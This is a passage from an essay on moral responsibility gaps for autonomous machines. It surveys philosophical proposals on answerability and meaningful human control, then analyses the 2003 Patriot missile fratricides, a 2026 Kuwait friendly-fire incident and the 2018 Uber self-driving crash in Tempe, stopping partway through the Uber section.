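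Kiener is right about blame. A person who volunteers to be a scapegoat has still not committed the crime, even if the scheme is, as Champagne and Tonkens describe it, scapegoating without the arbitrariness. The scheme is more valuable before the war starts, because it gives a powerful person a reason to be careful and lets everyone know whom to question if something goes wrong. An army could get both benefits without threatening to imprison a commander who had done nothing wrong.

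### Taking responsibility afterwards

Kiener (2025) develops a milder proposal. He argues that taking responsibility is a normative power, an ability to change what people owe each other just by communicating the intention to do so. In the most familiar example, someone who promises to help a friend move house takes on a duty to help. Kiener thinks an engineer can likewise make herself answerable for harm that a machine caused, even after the harm has happened. She then owes the victim an explanation, and perhaps an apology and some effort to prevent it from happening again.

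The argument for this power extends the philosopher David Owens's theory that promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others are obliged to do for them. Kiener adds that victims have an interest in being owed an answer, not just in hearing one. An engineer who explains the accident out of kindness can stop when the questions become awkward. If she owes the explanation, the victim can insist on it or release her from it, and so has some say in what happens next.

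The power has limits:

- Only people who were involved in developing or using the system have it. A stranger who claimed responsibility might insult the victims, or distract attention from the people who ought to speak.
- It covers answerability only. Nobody can make herself culpable or deserving of punishment in this way.
- Using it is normally optional, so there is no guarantee that anyone will.

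An offer to answer is worth more from someone who was close to the harm or contributed a lot to it. These may be different people, since a machine's user was probably nearer when it failed, but its programmer may have had more to do with the failure. Kiener also thinks that coming forward is obligatory when the harm is severe and nobody else could respond meaningfully. An employer could make this duty a condition of certain jobs. Such a condition is less unfair than the blank cheque, because having to explain oneself is a much lighter burden than going to prison.

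The claim that coming forward can be obligatory creates a difficulty for the rest of Kiener's theory. If the engineer must come forward, the victim already had a claim on her, and her words seem to create less than Kiener suggests. He replies that a promise can still make a vague existing duty definite, as when a man who ought to help his friend move promises to arrive at nine on Saturday. This fits Kiener's better-known view that a great many people are answerable for what an automated lorry does. The family cannot question them all, and a volunteer gives them somebody to start with. Taking responsibility may therefore be most useful for choosing among people who are already answerable.

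### Designers and what they build

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that taking responsibility can be required, not just voluntary. In Goetze's example, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it and may not be to blame, but everyone expects them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a diner at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what it is to be a parent.

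Goetze calls the parents' relation to the child's behaviour "moral entanglement". People are morally entangled with something when it is unclear where their own agency ends and its behaviour begins. This gives them a reason to take on some of a culprit's duties, even though they are not culprits. Entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to who the person is, and only strong entanglement creates an obligation. Parents who ignored the gravy would therefore behave worse than a citizen who never apologised for her country's wars.

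Goetze argues that designers are entangled with their machines even when the machines learn. The designers choose the training data and the reward (the score that the machine learns to increase), and decide when training is finished. Their profession also puts them in the best position to anticipate and correct harm. If a drone kills a child, its designers should apologise, offer compensation if they can, explain how it happened, and change the system or stop working for the military. They may also take some credit when a machine does good, as a dog's owner may when the dog rescues a stranger.

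A professional code could impose the same duties. Goetze objects that such codes do not explain why the duties should fall on designers, which entanglement is meant to explain. But the part of the explanation about identity works much better for parents than for engineers. Two programmers might write equal parts of the drone's software, one devoted to her profession and the other doing the job to pay her rent. By that reasoning, the devoted programmer seems to owe the dead child's family more, which the family has no reason to accept.

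The unclear boundary is also a strange basis for a duty. If an investigation showed exactly which parts of the drone's behaviour came from the designers' choices, the designers would still owe the family just as much. It seems simpler to say that they owe a response because they shaped the thing that killed the child. They would then be answerable and have a duty to make amends. Goetze accepts that they may not be blameworthy, so any culpability gap remains.

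### Adapting the practice of blame

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that technology creates no special responsibility gap, because people can adapt their practices of holding others responsible to fit new kinds of agent. They already respond differently to a friend, a teenager and a bank. In a companion paper, *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), he considers how far people can hold machines themselves responsible.

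The computer scientist Thomas Hellström has suggested that when engineers retrain a learning machine with a penalty for harm it caused, the penalty has something like the effect of blame. Goetze replies that this is more like retraining a dangerous dog. The difference between blame and retraining may not matter for preventing harm, since a dog that has stopped biting is safe. It matters more to the person who was bitten, because the dog has not acknowledged doing anything to them.

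Whether adapted practices are good enough depends on what blame is for. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, collects the purposes philosophers have proposed. Blame may deter wrongdoing or teach people to notice moral reasons. It may tell a wrongdoer what he has done, in the hope that he will feel remorse. It may protest the suggestion that the victim's interests do not count, or help people work out new rules when circumstances change. Some people think wrongdoers simply deserve it. Gogoshin assumes that machines do leave responsibility gaps but is not worried by them, on the grounds that blame was already harmful and unjustified and that machines do not threaten the good things people associate with it.

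Some of these purposes can be served without a culprit. A regulator can deter careless companies by threatening to withdraw their licences, and a public inquiry can work out new rules. Protest is harder to replace because it needs someone who can understand it. A company can give the woman part of what she wanted by publicly admitting that she should never have been hurt, even if it was not at fault. But however we change our practices, nobody can feel remorse for a wrong that nobody committed.

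Tigard is right that responsibility practices are flexible, but they can also change for the worse. A society might get used to blaming whichever employee was nearest to the machine. It would then always have someone to blame, but would often treat that person unjustly.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to deal with all four of their gaps before anything goes wrong, by building systems that remain under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven worked out this idea in 2018. It has two conditions:

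1. **Tracking:** the system responds to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
2. **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

"Tracing" has a slightly different meaning here. It means arranging in advance for there to be a suitable person to find if anyone needs to look for one, rather than following a harm back to an earlier decision.

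We can test both conditions on an electric door in a care home. The door locks at ten every night to keep residents with dementia from wandering into the road, and it unlocks when the fire alarm sounds. One night a heater smoulders in the corridor. The only smoke detector is in the kitchen, so the alarm does not sound, the door stays locked and a resident chokes.

The door failed the tracking test. The staff had a good reason to keep it locked, but that reason no longer applied once staying inside was more dangerous than going out. The door responded to the alarm, which usually sounds when there is danger but did not that night. A detector in the corridor or a release button for the staff would have helped.

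The door passed the tracing test if the manager knew that it relied on a single detector and that the residents' families would rightly hold her responsible if it trapped someone. It failed if the manager assumed that the installer took care of safety, the installer assumed that the manager had read the instructions, and the nurse on duty thought the door would open if she pushed it.

A system can pass one test and fail the other. If the manager knew about the missing detector and did nothing, tracing succeeds but tracking fails, and she is culpable in the ordinary way. If the detectors are all in the right places but nobody in the building understands them, tracking succeeds but tracing fails. The residents are then safe only until someone builds a new wing, because nobody will realise that it needs a detector too. Broadly, tracking makes harm less likely, and tracing makes it more likely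 that someone can answer for the harm that still occurs.

Neither test requires a person at the controls. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks stress that for meaningful control, operators must not only supervise the machine but also know how to influence it in light of the relevant reasons. They think companies need the same thing. If a firm's roles fit together badly, a warning from one employee may never reach the colleague who could act on it.

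A learning machine makes both tests harder to pass. Its designers may not know what it is responding to, and the person who is supposed to understand it may know only what kinds of mistakes it makes. Even a system that passes both tests can do harm. The hospital that installed the learning lifts could have fully passed them, and its patient would still have died of an infection that nobody had reason to expect. Meaningful human control should make such cases rarer, but it does not ensure that someone is to blame when one occurs.

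### Control gaps in place of responsibility gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would drop the idea of a responsibility gap because they think blame cannot be both fitting and impossible to assign. Their principle that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible is plausible, but it may not apply to everything people owe. A bankrupt woman who cannot repay a loan still owes the money. Perhaps the families of the forty soldiers killed by the autonomous weapon are like her creditors, with a just claim that nobody can satisfy. Unlike her creditors, though, the families cannot name anyone who owes them a culprit's remorse, which makes their claim hard to distinguish from a wish.

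Veluwenkamp and Hindriks replace the concept of a responsibility gap with that of a control gap. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has less of it than he should, and so exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. A machine cannot recognise moral reasons, but its makers can build it to act roughly as if it did. How closely it must imitate moral control depends on how much risk is acceptable. The standard may be stricter for machines than for people, because we forgive some weaknesses in people that engineers could remove from a machine.

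The people who make, maintain and regulate a machine have what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a duty of moral control, a duty to ensure that it has no control gap. This is a second-order duty, because its purpose is to make it possible to meet other duties. A lorry ought not to hit pedestrians, and its makers ought to ensure that it can avoid them. They can neglect this duty without anyone being hurt. A lorry with bad brakes has a control gap, and somebody is at fault, even if it has not yet hit anyone.

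There are four ways to close a control gap:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Make the machine or organisation a true moral agent | A company gives its ethics committee the power to stop a launch |
| Give people meaningful control over it | The care home installs a release button and trains the night staff to use it |
| Add safety barriers | A lorry has a fixed speed limit that its learned software cannot override |
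| Restrict where and how it operates | A regulator keeps drones away from built-up areas |

The last method is already part of the debate about weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* argues that in modern drone warfare operators often lack the communications link, the time or the attention to approve each strike. It proposes that commanders should instead decide in advance which certified systems may act, with how much autonomy, where on the battlefield and for how long. Commanders would then make the decision when they have time to think about it. Their later answers would also be more useful, because they would have a definite decision to explain.

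The idea of a control gap is especially helpful when an operator seems to be at fault. Dan, who had one second to stop his lorry, had an excuse because other people had given him an impossible job. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that it is a sign of a control gap in the organisation when operators are blameless but the people who set up the system are to blame. They also reject the worry that companies could use machines to escape blame, because anyone who sets up a machine to do wrong in her place is to blame for setting it up.

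They go too far when they say that a control gap in a machine must be due to a failure by its makers. A machine may be much more dangerous than anyone could have known. If that counts as a control gap, its makers may have done nothing wrong. If only knowable risks count, then closing every control gap still leaves some very dangerous machines in use. The hospital lifts are an example, at least until the first patient's death reveals the danger.

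### Whether this solves the problem or replaces it

Veluwenkamp (2025) later proposed replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones: the epistemic responsibility gap, in which the culprit is hard to identify, and control misalignment, in which control is wrongly distributed. The care home would have an epistemic gap if someone had disconnected the corridor detector and nobody could find out who. It would have a control misalignment if the installer could unlock the door from an office fifty miles away but the nurse standing beside it could not.

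The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. Better records help identify who disconnected the detector, but the nurse would still need a button. For regulators and engineers, these two problems are probably more important than the one Matthias described, since they are common and people can do something about them.

But neither concept describes the case of the forty soldiers. Everybody knows who built the weapon, who sent it and why, so there is no hidden culprit. The risk was acceptable and nobody could have reduced it, so there is no misplaced control either. Veluwenkamp could say that the deaths were a terrible accident and there was never anything else to describe. That may be correct, but the two new concepts do not show it. Veluwenkamp would need either the argument that the old concept is incoherent or a separate argument that the families are mistaken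 to demand a culprit. Someone who rejects both arguments will think that Veluwenkamp has replaced the original problem with two easier ones.

### When a gap ought to be filled

Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, takes a more practical approach. He does not assume that every gap is a disaster or that every gap is an illusion, and proposes that people should fill one when six conditions hold:

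1. The gap arises in circumstances that threaten more than trivial harm.
2. The gap is unavoidable, or there are reasons to let it arise.
3. It is possible to address the harm.
4. Addressing it would achieve some good connected with responsibility.
5. There are reasons to call on a particular person to address it.
6. There is no other way to achieve that good.

The second condition fits well with the duty of moral control. If the care home can avoid a gap by installing a button, it should do that rather than appoint someone to apologise when the door traps a resident. Gaps should be filled only where prevention has failed or would cost too much.

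The sixth condition applies differently to compensation and explanation. If an insurance fund can compensate the soldiers' families, nobody needs to become responsible just so that they are paid. An inquiry could tell the families what happened, but it could not explain on the commander's behalf why she thought the risk was worth taking. The deaths were serious, she had good reasons to use the weapon, and she is the obvious person to ask, so there is a strong case for requiring her to give that explanation.

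The same conditions give little support to finding someone to punish. Doing so might satisfy the wish behind Danaher's retribution gap, and on some theories punishing wrongdoers is a good connected with responsibility. But the fifth condition requires a reason to call on a particular person, and nobody did anything to deserve punishment. Champagne and Tonkens would have someone sign in advance to accept responsibility. The families would then have a person to blame, but all she would have done is sign.

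## The Patriot fratricides of 2003

The example of the forty surrendering soldiers is imaginary, and it stipulates that everyone who made or sent the weapon was careful. After a real death, investigators have to find out what people knew and what they could have done. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen. Armed forces call such mistaken killings of their own or allied troops fratricide. In both cases a computer had classified the target under human supervision, and several official bodies later examined what had gone wrong.

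### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a van in which two soldiers watch what the radar detects. A computer classifies each object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other threat. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the soldiers have only supervisory control. In both modes, they can abort a missile in flight.

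Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where it is easier to confuse one object with another. Early studies found that its automatic mode could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and when the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

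This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriots had to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles. A ballistic missile arrives too quickly for people to manage each step of the response, so the crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with the results, and Hawley thinks this made it complacent. He also criticises automatic mode for being mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence what the system does.

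### Tornado ZG710

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, local time (late on 22 March in the official record), a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. On the ground, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. The battery sent an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

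The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules for defending themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them had the target been a real missile.

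Three years later, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) put the decision time at less than ten seconds. The difference matters for the control condition because the crew could have radioed another unit in a minute but not in ten seconds. The RAF figure is probably more reliable because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. Hawley mentions his figure in passing while discussing how fast ballistic missiles arrive.

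The board also listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it meant the battery's isolation from its headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed. The crew therefore had the authority to stop the shot but lacked the information that would have given them a reason to.

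### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before any Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. The precaution worked only if everyone remembered that a launcher returned to ready would then fire without a further command.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier from near Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, which the command centre recorded as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front line, also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, according to a summary of the investigation by US Central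 Command, which ran the war. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the summary.

The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode, so the order had the same effect as an order to fire. Two missiles flew at White's aircraft and killed him.

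Central Command and Hawley disagree about what the operators had seen. Central Command concluded that they mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley says they saw a false track produced by electromagnetic interference. In his account, when the Patriot's missile neared the target's expected position, its seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found White's F/A-18 instead. Hawley believes the launch crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. If he is right about the interference, the second battery's report may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because two radars affected by the same interference can't independently confirm a track.

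### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements during the invasion. In nine they successfully engaged ballistic missiles, and in the other two they shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18, so 18% of the engagements were fratricides. Hawley reports that this rate led the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre to ask for a study of the crews' performance.

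The rate looks very different if we count flights. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in thirty days, while Iraq launched nine tactical ballistic missiles, according to a SpaceNews report on a summary by the Defense Science Board, an independent committee that advises the US defence secretary. A pilot was very unlikely to be shot down by a Patriot, but the same numbers made false alarms easy to foresee for anyone planning the air campaign. If a system mistook only one sortie in ten thousand for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, though not every sortie passed near a Patriot.

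The Defense Science Board still called the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", and one analyst told SpaceNews that it had probably saved hundreds of lives. Those benefits do not show that the three deaths resulted from an acceptable risk, which is how Hindriks and Veluwenkamp describe blameless harms in general. A risk is acceptable only if people have taken the reasonable precautions against it, and investigators found several that nobody had taken.

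### Who controlled each cause

The RAF board listed eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. It did not say who was to blame for them, but readers can work out roughly who controlled each one from its account of the command arrangements.

| Factor | What the board found | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | Covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and should have been much tighter, based on the known Iraqi threat | The Army officials and contractors who set the criteria |
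| Rules of engagement | Not robust enough to prevent a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft | The commanders who issued the rules |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | The US Army |
| Battery working alone | No direct link to headquarters because equipment was still in transit | The commanders who put the battery into service without it |
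| Identification procedures | The battery lacked the codes for an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used | The battery and its headquarters |
| The Tornado's transponder | Had a fault that the aircrew did not know about, probably a loss of power | The RAF and whoever designed the installation |
| Routes and airspace control | Procedures did not take account of where the Patriots were | The coalition's air operations centre and the land headquarters |
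| Orders and instructions | Misleading about flying without a working transponder | Whoever wrote the aircrew's instructions |

The two airmen controlled none of these. They followed the published speed and height procedures, and there is evidence that the navigator checked the transponder's switches at the right times. Coalition planners had a procedure for aircraft whose transponders had failed, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure, and the cockpit did not show certain power faults. The ground crew tested the encrypted signal before take-off, as the rules required, and it worked. An RAF unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported nothing wrong.

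The Patriot crew also controlled very little. They could decide whether to fire, but others had decided what the symbol on the screen meant, how far to trust it and what to do when it appeared. Perhaps the crew could have pressed harder for the missing codes, though the board thought the poor link to headquarters might have made them hard to get.

This is the problem of many hands, made harder because the people involved belonged to different organisations. The air commander in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's Patriots. Planners drew up aircraft routes and the Army positioned batteries, but the routes and positions did not fit together. The British were responsible for a transponder that could fail without warning, and the Americans for a missile system that treated an unresponsive aircraft as a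 possible threat. Neither fault was bound to kill anyone by itself. The board concluded that a reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the shooting, so the Patriot's broad criteria would have done no harm that night if the transponder had worked.

Many of these people could say they had followed the procedures. That is a good excuse for the ground crew and the soldiers in the van, but it does not help whoever wrote the procedures. Tracing responsibility leads back to them, and the question is whether they should have known better.

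### The official verdicts

Central Command announced its findings on the Tornado shootdown in May 2004, the same month the Ministry of Defence published its summary. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody had faced charges or discipline. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, which the RAF board treated as one of eight causes. Someone who read only the American announcement might blame the accident on faulty British equipment.

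The finding about the crew seems right. They reasonably believed that a missile was about to hit them, which in Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's terms is an excuse of innocent ignorance. But the finding does not settle whether the people who trained the crew were negligent.

The US Army's board was harsher about the F/A-18. It recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement, reasoning that he had enough evidence to do so after the launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias. The timing supports Hawley. White radioed that he had seen the missiles launch, and his father said they destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds later. In that time, the director would have had to notice that the batteries had fired, realise that the target was not a missile, and abort.

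The case against the director's earlier order is stronger. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and someone in his position should know what his orders will do. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a republished NBC News report, quotes Central Command's finding that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated". But less than two weeks earlier, commanders had turned a routine order to prepare into an order to fire, and he gave it when he thought a missile was about to hit American troops. He may have been slightly at fault, but a reprimand would still have put most of the blame on the operator nearest the machine, a pattern that some writers call a moral crumple zone.

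The Army apparently never issued the reprimand. In December 2004 a spokeswoman for Central Command told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted" and that there were no plans to punish anyone. The Army may still have issued one, because it can treat a reprimand as an administrative measure rather than a punishment. But there is no sign that anyone faced anything more serious than a reprimand over either shooting.

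White's father did not want anyone punished. He had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, and he said that he did not hold "these young men" responsible. Danaher expects bereaved people to look for a culprit, but White's father did not look for one among the soldiers who fired. He did not discuss what he thought of their superiors.

US investigators sometimes blame an individual for a fratricide. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an enemy missile. Task & Purpose reported that Navy investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy removed the captain from his post in January 2025, though according to Marine Corps Times (2025) it would not say what other action it had taken. The captain had made a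 decision that investigators could judge. In 2003, by contrast, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had done what the Army trained them to do, and the tactical director had not meant to fire.

### Decisions made years earlier

The general at the air defence centre asked Hawley how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at this kind of supervision. Supervisors pay less attention when a machine usually works, a problem known as automation complacency. A commander who blames a crew for losing concentration is faulting them for something almost any crew would do.

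Hawley and his colleagues read the reports of the boards of inquiry, conducted interviews and watched crews train. They traced the shootings to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years before. The designers had automated much of the work without establishing what was left for the operators or whether people could do it. Tests then showed that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The developers did not fully correct this problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested that assumption.

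The Army also made the crews' job harder by reducing their training after 1991 and putting less experienced people in important positions. According to Hawley, it taught crews to trust the system "without question". The Army's own board criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and wrote that the Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley later concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

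In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence, and he urged the people developing the system and its training to be careful with automatic mode. He says his warnings had no effect. After the shootings he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

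This story comes from Hawley himself, and people who gave warnings tend to remember them as clearer than they were. But the rest of the evidence does not depend on his memory. The Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and had given the Patriot too much autonomy. According to SpaceNews, the board found that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed them. Hawley also reviewed twenty years of reports from the Army programme that is supposed to fit equipment to the people who use it, and found that its specialists, members of his own profession, had missed the most important problems too.

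### Putting the four questions to the case

Blame for the shootings belongs mostly to people far from the launchers. Some of them knew from tests that the Patriot could confuse one kind of target with another, and could have told the crews or given them practice with false alarms. They could not have predicted that this Tornado would be shot down that night, but they could foresee that a Patriot might shoot down a friendly aircraft, so it was negligent not to take easy precautions.

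It is harder to say who was negligent. The Patriot had been in development or service for about twenty-five years, and its crews had gradually gone from operating the system to supervising it. An officer who approved one software upgrade or shortened one training course may have done little wrong. The Army as an organisation is easier to blame. It had the test results and controlled the training, so it met List's conditions about information and control even if no single officer had put all the facts together. Commanders may also be at fault under the ordinary rule that they must take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but the published findings do not show which of them knew about the tests.

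Raytheon, which builds the Patriot, said the Defense Science Board's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. Central Command said the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules. Each statement is a reason not to hold one party responsible. But on Matthias's account of the operating manual, the people who knew that the Patriot made these mistakes were still responsible for them, because nobody had properly explained the mistakes to the crews.

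The families did receive some answers. The Ministry of Defence published a detailed explanation of the Tornado's loss about fourteen months later. White's family waited more than twenty months, and the summary that Central Command then released did not explain why the operators had mistaken an aircraft for a missile. Hawley, a research psychologist, published a much more informative account of the false track and the misunderstood order, but not until 2017. If Kiener is right that people who cause a death owe the victim's family an explanation, Hawley's essay is a poor substitute for one from the commanders.

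Public accountability was also incomplete. The Defense Science Board reviewed the Army's conduct and criticised it, and the RAF shared information with the American investigators. But the full reports of the US Army's boards and the Defense Science Board are classified, so the public can read their conclusions and a few quotations but cannot check the evidence or find out who ignored the tests.

Before the war, the Army clearly had a duty to prevent such accidents, and it neglected that duty. Afterwards, many people acted to prevent more. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure, and for each aircraft to confirm after take-off that its transponder worked. The US Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without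 its specific permission. This prevented another fratricide, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. No more missiles came, so the delay did no harm.

Despite the improvements, crews again committed simulated fratricides in a 2006 operational test of new Patriot software, under conditions like those of 2003. Hawley says the request to release the software mostly did not address these problems. In 2017 he reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not practised.

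Defenders of responsibility gaps can fairly reply that the Patriot differs from the machines they have in mind. Engineers had programmed the criteria that matched the Tornado to a missile, so someone could have read them, compared them with the weapons Iraq actually had, and tightened them. Matthias was writing about machines whose makers cannot do this. The Patriot case shows that a harm can look like a responsibility gap because everyone at the scene has an excuse, even though people who made earlier decisions may be responsible. It cannot show that someone earlier will always be responsible, particularly if a machine has learned its criteria from data.

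The investigators' silence about individuals is also poor evidence that no individual was to blame. An accident board looks for causes so that others can remove them. When the RAF board calls training a contributory factor, it neither accuses nor clears the trainers. Central Command did consider negligence, but its public verdict on the Tornado cleared only the crew, and it was judging a war it had run itself. The record therefore shows that hardly anyone was held to blame. No board set out to determine whether anyone deserved blame, though Hawley's evidence suggests that some people did.

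### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during the war with Iran. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and reported that all six crew members had ejected safely. Kuwait owns Patriots, and the incident resembled those of 2003. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) claimed that the consensus pointed to a Patriot, and treated the incident as a warning about AI in weapons.

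Later evidence points to a piloted aircraft instead. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which three people familiar with the initial findings blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Air Data News notes that the damage to one F-15 was consistent with a missile from behind, which fits an attack by another aircraft. According to Janes, Iranian pilots later claimed that their raid on a base in Kuwait had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting at their allies, but the pilots had an obvious reason to take credit.

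Investigators do not seem to have published a finding about the weapon or the cause. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three aircraft only as losses to friendly fire. In December, Toropin (2026) still attributed them to Kuwaiti air defences in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, an article about an American F-16 that went down on 4 December. In that case, Central Command took only two days to say that another US aircraft had fired on the F-16.

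The Kuwaiti incident is therefore not evidence for or against responsibility gaps. If the Wall Street Journal's sources are right, a pilot fired, and investigators can begin by asking him what he saw and why he did it.

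## The Uber crash in Tempe

The Patriot crew followed their Army training when they shot down the Tornado, but Rafaela Vasquez did not follow her training from Uber. On the night of 18 March 2018 she was behind the wheel of one of the company's self-driving test cars in Tempe, Arizona. Her job was to watch the road and take over when necessary, but she spent much of the trip looking down, and a television show was streaming on her phone. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

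There may still be a responsibility gap even though Vasquez, the supervisor, was clearly at fault, because other people had also made the crash more likely and the courts punished only her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the crash. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives enough detail to trace the failure to particular decisions, most of which Uber made long before that night.

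### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from how objects of that class usually move and where this one had already been. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane.

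The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains, however, that the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever the object's classification changed. The software also had no preset prediction of how objects classified as "other" would move, so it treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
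| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
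| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Herzberg was walking across the road from the driver's left. The sensors detected her repeatedly, each time a little closer to the car's lane, but the software treated her as a new object each time it reclassified her. It therefore never detected that she was crossing. The car was slowing slightly only because it was about to turn right at the next junction.

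The software could recognise pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but Uber had not programmed it to predict by default that they would cross there. It could still have predicted that someone would cross if it had kept classifying them as a pedestrian and measured their movement, but it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

The software finally placed Herzberg in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed, and in such emergencies the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alert sounded until it had passed, and by then Vasquez had already looked up. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

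### Whether the car could have stopped

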